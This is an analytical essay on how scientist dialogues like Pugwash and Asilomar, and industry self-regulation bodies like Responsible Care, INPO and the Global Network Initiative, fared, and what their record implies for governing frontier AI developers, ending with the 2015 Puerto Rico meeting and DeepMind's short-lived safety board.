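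*The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how a small committee, dominated at first by scientists from the three nuclear powers, chose the guests. Over three to five days, the guests discussed pre-circulated papers under the Chatham House Rule, then attended picnics, concerts and a banquet. The committee also kept small rooms free for private talks. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, particularly valued the informal conversations of 1957, in which a man could reply with only a frown or a smile. By 1967, about 430 scientists had attended at least once.

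The organisers maintained that scientists came as individuals and could put national loyalties aside for a few days. Kraft and Sachse call this an indispensable myth. It attracted participants and kept them coming during crises, even though they regularly argued along national lines.

Soviet delegates had the least independence. Their government picked them for political reliability, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. But this also meant that what they heard reached policymakers. Western scientists could criticise their governments openly, yet officials often distrusted them and few could reach policymakers. Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength": scientists in the more repressive system had better access to policymakers.

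Western governments took more interest in Pugwash after it met in Moscow in 1960, and it began to shift from Track 2 towards Track 1.5. They started sending people close to power, such as Henry Kissinger and Jerome Wiesner from the United States and Solly Zuckerman from Britain. They also tried to control their own side. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, recount that in the early 1960s the State Department barred members of an official arms control advisory board from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

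### The Dartmouth Conferences

A second series of meetings began at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1960. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, organised it with President Eisenhower's encouragement. Its guests included writers, economists and business people, so it had less technical expertise than Pugwash and a wider range of contacts.

The clearest effect came through Cousins. The third conference coincided with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and a priest with Vatican connections approached him there about opening a line to Moscow. Kraft and Sachse, citing the historian Allen Pietrobon, write that Cousins then acted as an unofficial courier between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, until August 1963. The conference helped by putting Cousins, whom both sides trusted, where the priest could reach him, but its sessions had little to do with the result.

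The Dartmouth series outlived the Cold War, and in 1993 its members set up a dialogue between factions in Tajikistan's civil war.

### The sealed stations and the test ban

Seismometers could detect underground explosions but often could not distinguish a small one from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet government saw these visits as a cover for spying.

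At a Pugwash conference in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed automatic seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes". Each country would host sealed instruments and periodically hand them over to an international authority, which would read the records. With enough of these stations, the authority would "need to request very few on-site inspections", according to the statement quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Newsletter* (1962). The newsletter also reports that American negotiators had already suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to manned ones, but this proposal had the support of Soviet scientists as well.

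The proposal reached both leaders within weeks. Khrushchev raised it in a private letter of 28 September. Kennedy, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, agreed that the conference had produced "some interesting suggestions". He objected that the two or three stations Khrushchev had in mind were far too few, and that the instruments would still leave some tremors unexplained, so inspectors would have to investigate on site. This is unusually good evidence that an idea passed from the conference to governments, because the leaders were discussing an unofficial proposal in secret, with no audience to impress.

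They still could not agree. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, also said that the boxes would not remove the need for verification, according to a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks records that in January 1963 Khrushchev agreed to move two of the proposed stations to suit Kennedy, and that officials met ten times that month. But the Soviet side would accept no more than two or three stations and two or three inspections a year, and would allow inspections only by invitation, according to the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. The Americans wanted seven or eight inspections, as a member of Parliament pointed out in Hansard's *Nuclear Tests*. That spring Khrushchev complained to Cousins that he had talked his colleagues into three inspections because he believed Washington would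 accept, and that the Americans had then made him look foolish.

The treaty of August 1963 avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests legal. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. It did not provide for the black boxes. Kennedy had already written that such a treaty was "within striking distance", so the Pugwash proposal can't have made it possible. The proposal may have helped keep the two sides talking over the winter.

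Public fear of fallout explains more. In 1954 the American Bravo hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive debris far beyond the test area. Three years later the chemist Linus Pauling started an appeal against testing, and 11,000 scientists around the world signed it within months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. Kennedy gave fallout as a reason to deal with these tests first. The Cuban crisis had also frightened both leaders. Von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, told a Pugwash meeting that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged, and gave this treaty as an example.

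The Soviet Union did eventually allow seismic stations on its soil. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to monitor the main nuclear test sites in both countries. By July American seismologists were running instruments near the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The physicist Frank von Hippel helped arrange the scheme with Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev.

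It is easier in this case to say what would have happened without the scientists. Official talks would hardly have produced the stations that summer, because the Reagan administration did not want a complete test ban and was not asking for the stations. But Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and was already looking for a way to show the world that he meant it. The scientists gave him one, and they weakened the argument that Moscow would never allow foreigners to monitor its tests. They did not persuade Washington to stop testing, and Soviet tests resumed in February 1987. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed only in 1996 and has never entered into force.

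### Missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile is meant to destroy an incoming missile. During the 1960s many American scientists came to think that these defences would make both countries less safe. If one side built them, the other could cheaply add enough warheads to overwhelm them, and the arms race would speed up. In a crisis, defences would also favour the side that struck first, because they would have to stop only the enemy missiles that survived the strike.

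American scientists put this case to Soviet colleagues at a Pugwash conference in India in January 1964. The Soviet delegates found it strange, because their country's military planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, and because most people think of defences as harmless. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, which tests each step of Evangelista's account, finds that the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January and more sympathetic later that year. Two American scientists who knew him attributed the change to informal meetings in between. According to Physics Today, two senior Soviet physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped persuade their government.

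This is a much larger change of mind than the forecasting studies found among people who disagreed about AI. The question was narrower, since it concerned how an adversary would respond to one weapon. The Americans could also discuss it repeatedly with people they had come to know. A smaller US–Soviet study group on disarmament grew out of Pugwash and allowed more frequent discussion. Rani concludes that these extra meetings were crucial and would not have happened without the contacts made at the conferences.

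But in June 1967, more than three years after the meeting in India, the Soviet government still rejected the argument, despite any lobbying by Soviet scientists. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences. Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack was not.

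A year later Moscow agreed to talks on both offensive and defensive missiles. The talks began in November 1969, and the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites, a limit they reduced to one in 1974. Historians have offered several explanations for why the Soviets changed their position.

| Explanation | What supports it | What it leaves unexplained |
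|---|---|---|
| Scientists persuaded the leaders | Senior Soviet scientists changed their minds, and Moscow later used their argument | Why Kosygin rejected it in 1967; little record survives of scientists putting it to leaders |
| Parity | By 1969 the Soviet missile force had nearly caught up with the American one | Why Moscow would give up defences in particular |
| Fear of an American system | Moscow agreed to talks nine months after Washington announced one | Why Moscow did not simply build more of its own |
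| Cost and poor performance | Soviet projects had failed, and extra warheads could beat them cheaply | Whether all the leaders' advisers had lost hope in the technology |
| Leaders wanted a deal | Kosygin and the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, were keen on an arms control success | Why they would trade away a weapon they still believed in |

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a study of the movements that tried to end the arms race, makes the fullest case for the scientists. His archival work showed that delegates had access to the leadership at the right moments. Officials also followed the scientists' debates. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a military delegate opposed them, and their disagreement attracted attention in Moscow. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group that December.

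The archival evidence is also biased. Evangelista found one report particularly valuable, but Millionshchikov wrote it in September 1972, four months after the treaty, to persuade the government to keep supporting Soviet participation in Pugwash, so he had good reason to claim some credit. Records of the leaders' own deliberations are harder to find. In Russian Peace and Democracy's interview notes, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Evangelista says that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope.

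The political scientist Emanuel Adler argues in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) that nuclear arms control came from an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect. Nobody had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on the experts' theories of how one might start. These theories shaped American policy and then spread to the Soviet Union. Adler could be right even if Pugwash mattered little, because American officials carried the same ideas into official talks, as McNamara did at Glassboro.

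Rani thinks two possibilities are about equally likely. If every technical adviser in Moscow had given up on missile defence, the leaders lost almost nothing by signing and would probably have done so anyway. If some advisers were still hopeful, the scientists' warnings may have been decisive. Even in the first case, Pugwash may have contributed to the advisers' pessimism, since the Americans had also argued in 1964 that the defences would not work against a determined opponent, although the Soviets would have drawn the same conclusion from their own failed tests.

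Whatever caused it, the treaty slowed the arms race less than its supporters had hoped. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972. Rani sees the treaty's main benefit as better relations and easier negotiations later. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### Asilomar and the rules for genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and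 on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast where AI researchers would meet in 2017. Berg, David Baltimore, Sydney Brenner, Richard Roblin and Maxine Singer organised it. About 140 people came from the United States and a dozen other countries, including several from the Soviet Union. Most were molecular biologists. The organisers also invited a few lawyers and 16 journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

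The scientists at Asilomar disagreed for three days, and some thought the risks imaginary and resented any rules. On the last evening, lawyers explained that a laboratory could face ruinous damages if an infected worker or neighbour sued. Accounts of the meeting often describe this session as a turning point. That fits the logic of the stag hunt, because the prospect of lawsuits made careless work more expensive even for scientists who doubted the danger.

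The next morning nearly everyone accepted a statement that ended the pause and matched safeguards to risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The scientists agreed to keep deferring a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Grant holders had to follow the guidelines or risk losing their funding. Private companies did not have to follow them, but most said they would.

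The conference deserves only part of the credit. NIH had set up its advisory committee in October 1974, in response to the letter, and the committee first met the day after Asilomar ended. A British government working party reported on the same risks a month before the conference. Some kind of regulation was therefore coming anyway. Asilomar gave regulators principles that most of the field had already accepted, which probably made the rules quicker to write and easier to enforce.

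The rules soon came under competitive pressure. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other groups to copy the gene for insulin, used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but reported the lapse only later. From 1978 NIH gradually relaxed the guidelines, as experiments suggested that the original fears had been exaggerated. Scientists therefore had to maintain most of the restraint for only a few years.

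### Who and what Asilomar left out

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the organisers kept the social and military uses of genetic engineering out of the discussion by treating it as a problem of laboratory safety. They had left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda.

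Berg replied in later essays that the organisers had done this on purpose. They had only a few days, laboratories were waiting for an answer, and uses such as gene therapy still seemed speculative. He also pointed out that the journalists had reported the arguments in full.

Berg's reply is persuasive about the agenda, because a meeting that also had to settle the ethics of altering people would probably not have agreed on laboratory rules in four days. It is less persuasive about the public's role. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, most with no scientific training, to study the matter. After several months the panel recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH rules with a few extra precautions. Lay people could evidently handle the question, though they took longer than the scientists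 had.

The silence about weapons looks worse in hindsight, because while Soviet biologists attended Asilomar, their government was building a large secret programme to develop biological weapons, partly with the new genetic methods. But the leadership had already decided on the programme, and a session on weapons would hardly have changed its mind.

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting and reconsider its legacy. This time the organisers put biological weapons on the agenda, along with AI in biology and synthetic cells, and invited social scientists, ethicists and people from industry. The participants issued separate appeals rather than one agreed set of rules. The harder subject may explain this as much as the longer guest list, but the outcome supports Berg's view that a narrow agenda makes agreement easier.

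### How far the lessons carry over to AI

The meetings had the most effect when a participant could reach someone with the power to act. Soviet physicists could reach the Kremlin, Velikhov could speak directly to Gorbachev, and NIH could withhold grants. In each case the idea was also specific enough to adopt, and the decision-makers had their own reasons to want something like it. Pugwash did little to invent these ideas. American scientists had worked out the case against missile defence before they took it to India, and American diplomats had thought of unmanned stations first.

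Power in AI companies is concentrated, as it was in the Soviet system, and a senior researcher may see the chief executive every week. But the researcher often also owns shares in the company. Gardels contrasts disinterested scientists, who know the technology from the inside, with the people who build and sell it for profit. Nobody at Pugwash stood to make a fortune from missile defence, whereas the person who best understands the danger in a commercial AI laboratory may also gain the most from ignoring it.

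Restraint also required less sacrifice in the earlier cases. The superpowers gave up defences that worked badly, and the 1963 treaty let them keep testing underground. The biologists lost some publications during their seven-month pause, when nobody had a product to sell. A frontier developer that stops for seven months may lose customers and investors to a rival.

No funder has as much power over AI companies as NIH had over American biologists, because most of the companies' money comes from investors and customers. Governments could gain similar power through licences or purchasing, but a forum can't. In the insulin race, scientists cut a corner even though their funding depended on following the rules, which suggests that AI companies without that pressure would cut corners too.

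Compliance is also harder to check with AI, because a shortened safety test leaves no trace like the shaking that a nuclear explosion causes hundreds of kilometres away. Biologists could test their fears in the laboratory within a few years. Some dangerous abilities of AI models can be tested in the same way, but an experiment on today's model may not settle what a much more capable one would do.

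In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, Berg wrote that scientists in publicly funded institutions should work out rules with the wider public as early as possible, because it is too late once company scientists dominate a field. Company scientists already dominate AI, so the experience of industries that tried to regulate themselves may be a better guide than that of the physicists and biologists.

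## What have corporate forums in other industries achieved?

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and in 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Each accident damaged the reputation of a whole industry and led rival companies to set up a programme to raise one another's standards. The programmes set rules and also served as forums where executives from competing companies regularly discussed their performance. American companies had to report their toxic emissions and reactor problems to the government, so researchers can compare what members promised with what they did.

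### Responsible Care

Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1985, and the main US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1989. The association required every member to follow ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much, so a company could comply by redesigning a chemical process or by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 it had never expelled a member for falling short.

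The association relied on embarrassment and advice instead of penalties. It held thousands of meetings a year at which well-run companies could press weaker ones to improve and show them how. Responsible Care is therefore a good test of whether regular talk between rivals improves their conduct when little else forces them to change. There was reason from the start to doubt that it would, because all members share the benefit of a better reputation, whichever companies pay for the improvements. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), an Australian study of the programme, had already identified this weakness.

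*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with the rest of the industry, using a federal register in which factories report their releases of toxic chemicals. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and 130 of the companies were members in 1990.

They first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each plant, they then estimated what a plant of its size and branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored it by how far its emissions were above or below that level. They averaged these scores for each company, giving larger plants more weight, and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

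The programme's members started out dirtier than similar companies and then improved more slowly. Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, so many members could truthfully report large cuts. But after 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about their old pace. This may be because critics turned their attention to companies outside the programme, in which case membership may have shielded members from pressure.

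The finding of slower improvement was not conclusive. King and Lenox also compared the same companies before and after they joined or left, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. This second test was weak because few companies had joined or left. The first test is also uncertain, because companies that struggle to cut pollution may be keener to join.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of the programme from the kind of company that joins it. They looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant under study, such as pressure on the company's other plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical facing local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, because it has to make some of the cuts anyway,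 but the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits.

Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme, based on data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so the increase equalled roughly four years of reductions. The paper's draft, which covered fewer plants, found increases only in some versions of the analysis, and they were about half as large. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither the draft nor the final paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

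Members seem to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three serious accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. That estimate is hard to believe, because it implies that members' plants would otherwise have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members' plants actually had. Simply matching members' plants with similar non-members' plants gave a smaller but still useful reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

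*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by the same researchers, attributes the contrast with pollution to cost. Accidents raise a company's insurance and legal bills, and managers can prevent many of them by paying closer attention. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and because the law did not limit several of the chemicals, a company might gain nothing by releasing less. People in Charness's experiments kept or broke their promises for much the same reason.

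### Outside certification

The association changed the programme after this criticism. In the Duke Chronicle's 2002 article *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, an association official said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. According to a federal report that King cites in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme improve. From 2005, members needed certification from outside auditors.

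Third-party certification made little measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. A likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, so a company could pass with a sound procedure for reducing waste even if its waste had not gone down.

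The programme continues. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 plants undergo outside audits. Since 2017, members' emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen by 45%, while their hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%, though more plants now report them. These totals can't show what the same companies would have done outside the programme.

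### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about them *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident at any plant could have ruined them all.

INPO's inspections are much tougher than a self-assessment. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies, a team of about 20 people inspected each site for two weeks every two years. About a third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, some of them for that inspection only. The people on loan could not come from the utility under inspection.

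Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out a grade for every site, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

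The industry's mutual insurer also charged utilities less to insure plants with good grades, and it would probably have considered withdrawing cover from a utility that left INPO.

All this got the attention of company leaders. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear reactors but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

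INPO also had the backing of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some workers were sleeping on the job. INPO wrote to the owner repeatedly but was not satisfied with the answers. In 1987, after peer pressure had failed for more than two years, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a plan for reopening, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and this criticism helped to remove several of the top executives responsible.

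INPO keeps its reports from the public so that plant staff will speak frankly. This spares companies embarrassment in the press but does not shield them from those who can penalise them. The insurer receives copies, and if a utility fails to report a breach of federal rules, INPO makes sure the regulator hears of it, according to INPO's chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). INPO can also take a complaint to a utility's board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend its membership.

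American reactors became much more reliable after 1979, and the National Commission gives INPO part of the credit. How much INPO deserves is hard to say, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore less rigorous than the evidence that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution.

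INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had built up over several years, during which both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has questioned whether an industry-funded institute can be impartial.

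### Companies at the same table as their critics

Responsible Care and INPO are associations of companies. Multi-stakeholder initiatives, such as the later Partnership on AI, also give seats to outsiders. One of the best known is the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors founded in 2008. Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison a journalist, and the founders wanted companies to resist government demands for such information. They spent two years negotiating principles on privacy and free expression.

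Independent assessors review each member company every two to three years. GNI's board, which includes the companies' critics, then decides whether the company is making a "good faith effort" to apply the principles and is improving over time, as the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment Toolkit* explains. In the 2021–22 round, assessors examined 11 companies, conducted 114 interviews and reviewed 88 cases, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023).

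But good faith is an easy standard to meet. In an earlier round, the board found all five companies compliant (Global Network Initiative, 2016). A company can sincerely try to protect its users and still give a government data it should have refused to hand over. No public register records such disclosures the way the federal one records toxic releases, so researchers can't easily test whether members protect users better than other companies do.

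The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that helped found GNI, left in October 2013. That summer, Edward Snowden's leaks had shown how extensively the US government was collecting data from technology companies. EFF objected that secrecy laws prevented the companies from telling other members about the government's demands, and it doubted that even a fully independent audit would uncover them. It did not accuse the companies of bad faith, and it still thought GNI was useful for cooperation, but it felt that it could no longer put its name to joint statements. Auditors of an AI company with classified government contracts would face the same problem.

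In 2020 the research group MSI Integrity published *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a study of 40 international multi-stakeholder initiatives that set standards for companies in fields such as palm oil, clothing and mining. Drawing on about a decade of work, the group compared how the initiatives chose their governing bodies, wrote and monitored their standards, and handled complaints. It also reviewed existing research on their results. It concluded that the initiatives had not succeeded in holding companies to account, protecting people from abuse or giving victims a remedy. Only about one in eight had representatives of the affected people on its governing body. MSI Integrity saw some value in the initiatives as places to learn and build trust, but it wanted governments to regulate companies as well.

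Defenders of such bodies say they were never meant to replace courts or regulators, and that they often operate in countries with little government enforcement. They also object to a single verdict on 40 very different organisations. This objection has some force, because the study mostly assessed how the bodies were designed, and good evidence on their results was scarce. Researchers who have measured results have sometimes found benefits. *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Kimberly Carlson and colleagues, 2018) used satellite images to compare plantations certified by the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil with similar uncertified ones. Certification reduced deforestation by about a third, although many certified plantations had little forest left.

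Critics have more power when they can enforce the agreement. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, clothing brands and trade unions signed a binding accord on factory safety. Engineers inspected the factories and published their findings, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration. One brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle a claim that it had not done enough to get its suppliers' factories repaired.

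### Whether forums delay laws or prepare them

Companies often hope that a voluntary programme will prevent government regulation, and sometimes it does. Electric utilities that opposed regulation of coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations, adopted a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on making rules. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The National Commission presents this as a warning about self-policing. But political opposition had blocked regulation before the utilities adopted their plan, so the plan may have done more to justify the lack of rules than to cause it.

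Offshore oil is a clearer case of delay. In the early 1990s the US government considered requiring oil companies to run formal safety management systems. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote a voluntary standard, which helped to delay regulation, and for years resisted attempts to make such systems compulsory. The government made them compulsory in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and killed 11 workers. The new rule adopted much of the institute's standard, so it was quicker to write.

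Something similar happened with the training of nuclear workers. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to issue rules or guidance on training. INPO already accredited training programmes, and in 1985 the NRC decided to rely on them instead of writing a binding rule. The advocacy group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that the law required binding instructions. The NRC issued them in 1993, using the same basic approach to training as INPO's programmes. Utilities had already been using that approach for years, which presumably made compliance easier.

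Voluntary standards can thus supply the content of a law while giving officials a reason to delay it. In these two cases, a fatal accident and a lawsuit ended the delay, not the companies' own discussions. A legislature can reduce the risk of delay by setting a date on which a voluntary standard becomes compulsory unless members meet agreed targets. If companies promise something at a forum and then lobby against a law that would require it, they probably want to be free to break the promise.

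### What separated the programmes that worked

King, writing for Tuck, finds that effective programmes have outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum in which members can revise the rules. Experience with certification suggests that checks do little without outside pressure. Auditors visited both chemical and nuclear plants, but a bad report on a nuclear plant could cost its owner money and, in the worst cases, put the plant's operating licence at risk.

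What auditors examine also matters. INPO's inspectors watched people operate the reactor and recorded how well its safety systems performed, whereas Responsible Care's early codes mainly required companies to have procedures. Where a programme helped without strong penalties, as Responsible Care seems to have helped reduce accidents, its members had their own financial reasons to improve.

INPO also had advantages no organiser could have arranged. King and Lenox point out that it had few members and that regulation limited competition between them. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to one in the next state. Competition has since increased in parts of the country, but INPO reports that utilities still share safety information. Rivals in other industries may find sharing harder. Oil executives worried that an institute like INPO would expose trade secrets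 or break antitrust law, which limits how far competitors may act together, including by punishing one another.

Like the nuclear utilities, frontier AI developers are few, and a disaster at one would hurt the others. But they compete much more fiercely, and a safety inspection could reveal technical secrets worth billions. The accord that AI chiefs reached in September 2026 provides for outside auditors. The chemical industry's record suggests that the auditors will change little unless they can test the models themselves and a developer faces consequences for a bad result.

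## What came of the first AI meetings, from 2015 to 2020?

Unlike the chemical and nuclear industries, which set up their programmes after disasters, AI researchers began meeting about the risks of their work before it had caused one. At the time, few companies had much to lose by talking about restraint. Some of these early meetings reached agreement easily, and commercial competition tested that agreement only later.

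### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The physicist Max Tegmark and others started the Future of Life Institute, a charity, in 2014. At the start of January 2015, it invited leading AI builders to spend a long weekend in San Juan with people who worried about where the technology was heading. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the aim as finding research that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls.

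The institute shared the organising with people it needed to attract. All three founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought a year earlier, sat on the scientific committee, along with senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. The guests included Elon Musk, Google's general counsel, and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had just published a book on the dangers of superintelligence. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped pay for the event (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*).

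The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. They left more than two hours each afternoon for discussion on the beach. The first full day dealt largely with jobs and the economy. The most divisive question, whether AI might rapidly improve itself beyond human control, came up late on the second day. The institute later published the names of those who came, but outsiders know much less about how they argued.

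Shortly afterwards the institute published an open letter on research priorities, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. The several thousand people who eventually signed it wanted more work on making AI systems reliable and beneficial. Signing was easy because they were not asking any company to slow down or give anything up.

The money that followed is better evidence of an effect. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, according to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018). By August the institute had chosen 37 research teams to share $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, a Future of Life Institute newsletter (2015) reports. The average was about $190,000 a team. One recipient, Thomas Dietterich, was president of the main scientific association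 for AI and had spoken on a panel in San Juan.

At the San Juan conference, Musk found an organisation ready to run a grant programme and researchers with a list of questions to work on. Without the conference, he might have given the money to somebody else, and it would probably have reached academic laboratories more slowly, if at all. Musk was already concerned about AI, and had invested in DeepMind partly to keep an eye on it. Mainstream researchers had also discussed the subject before. Two of the conference's organisers, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, had earlier chaired their association's panel on the long-term future of AI.

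These grants funded work that researchers already wanted to do and did not require any developer to behave differently. DeepMind's founders soon saw that goodwill had little effect once some of their guests became competitors.

### The safety board that met once

DeepMind's founders had set two conditions when they sold the company to Google: Google must not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists must oversee any artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could do anything a human brain can. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), an investigation based on interviews with more than 80 people, reports that Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions.

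The board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended, according to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from a biography of Musk. Musk left thinking the board was a sham, and it never met again.

Four months later Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, launched OpenAI as a non-profit competitor to Google. Hoffman was among its backers (Lashinsky, 2015, *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*). Hassabis felt betrayed. In *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, Sebastian Mallaby accuses Musk and Hoffman of accepting the invitation and then exploiting what they learned there to "double-cross" Hassabis (quoted in *Book review* on the forum LessWrong).

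The emails that came out through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI complicate that account. Readers can follow them in *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation of the court papers, and in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Together with the reporting by Metz and colleagues, they give this order of events:

| Date in 2015 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 May | Altman writes to Musk that someone other than Google should build advanced AI first, and suggests a new project |
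| 24 June | Altman sends a plan for a laboratory with 7 to 10 people to start; Musk replies "Agree on all" |
| July | Musk and Page quarrel at Musk's birthday party over whether machines should replace humans |
| A few weeks later | Musk dines with Altman and several researchers to discuss a laboratory |
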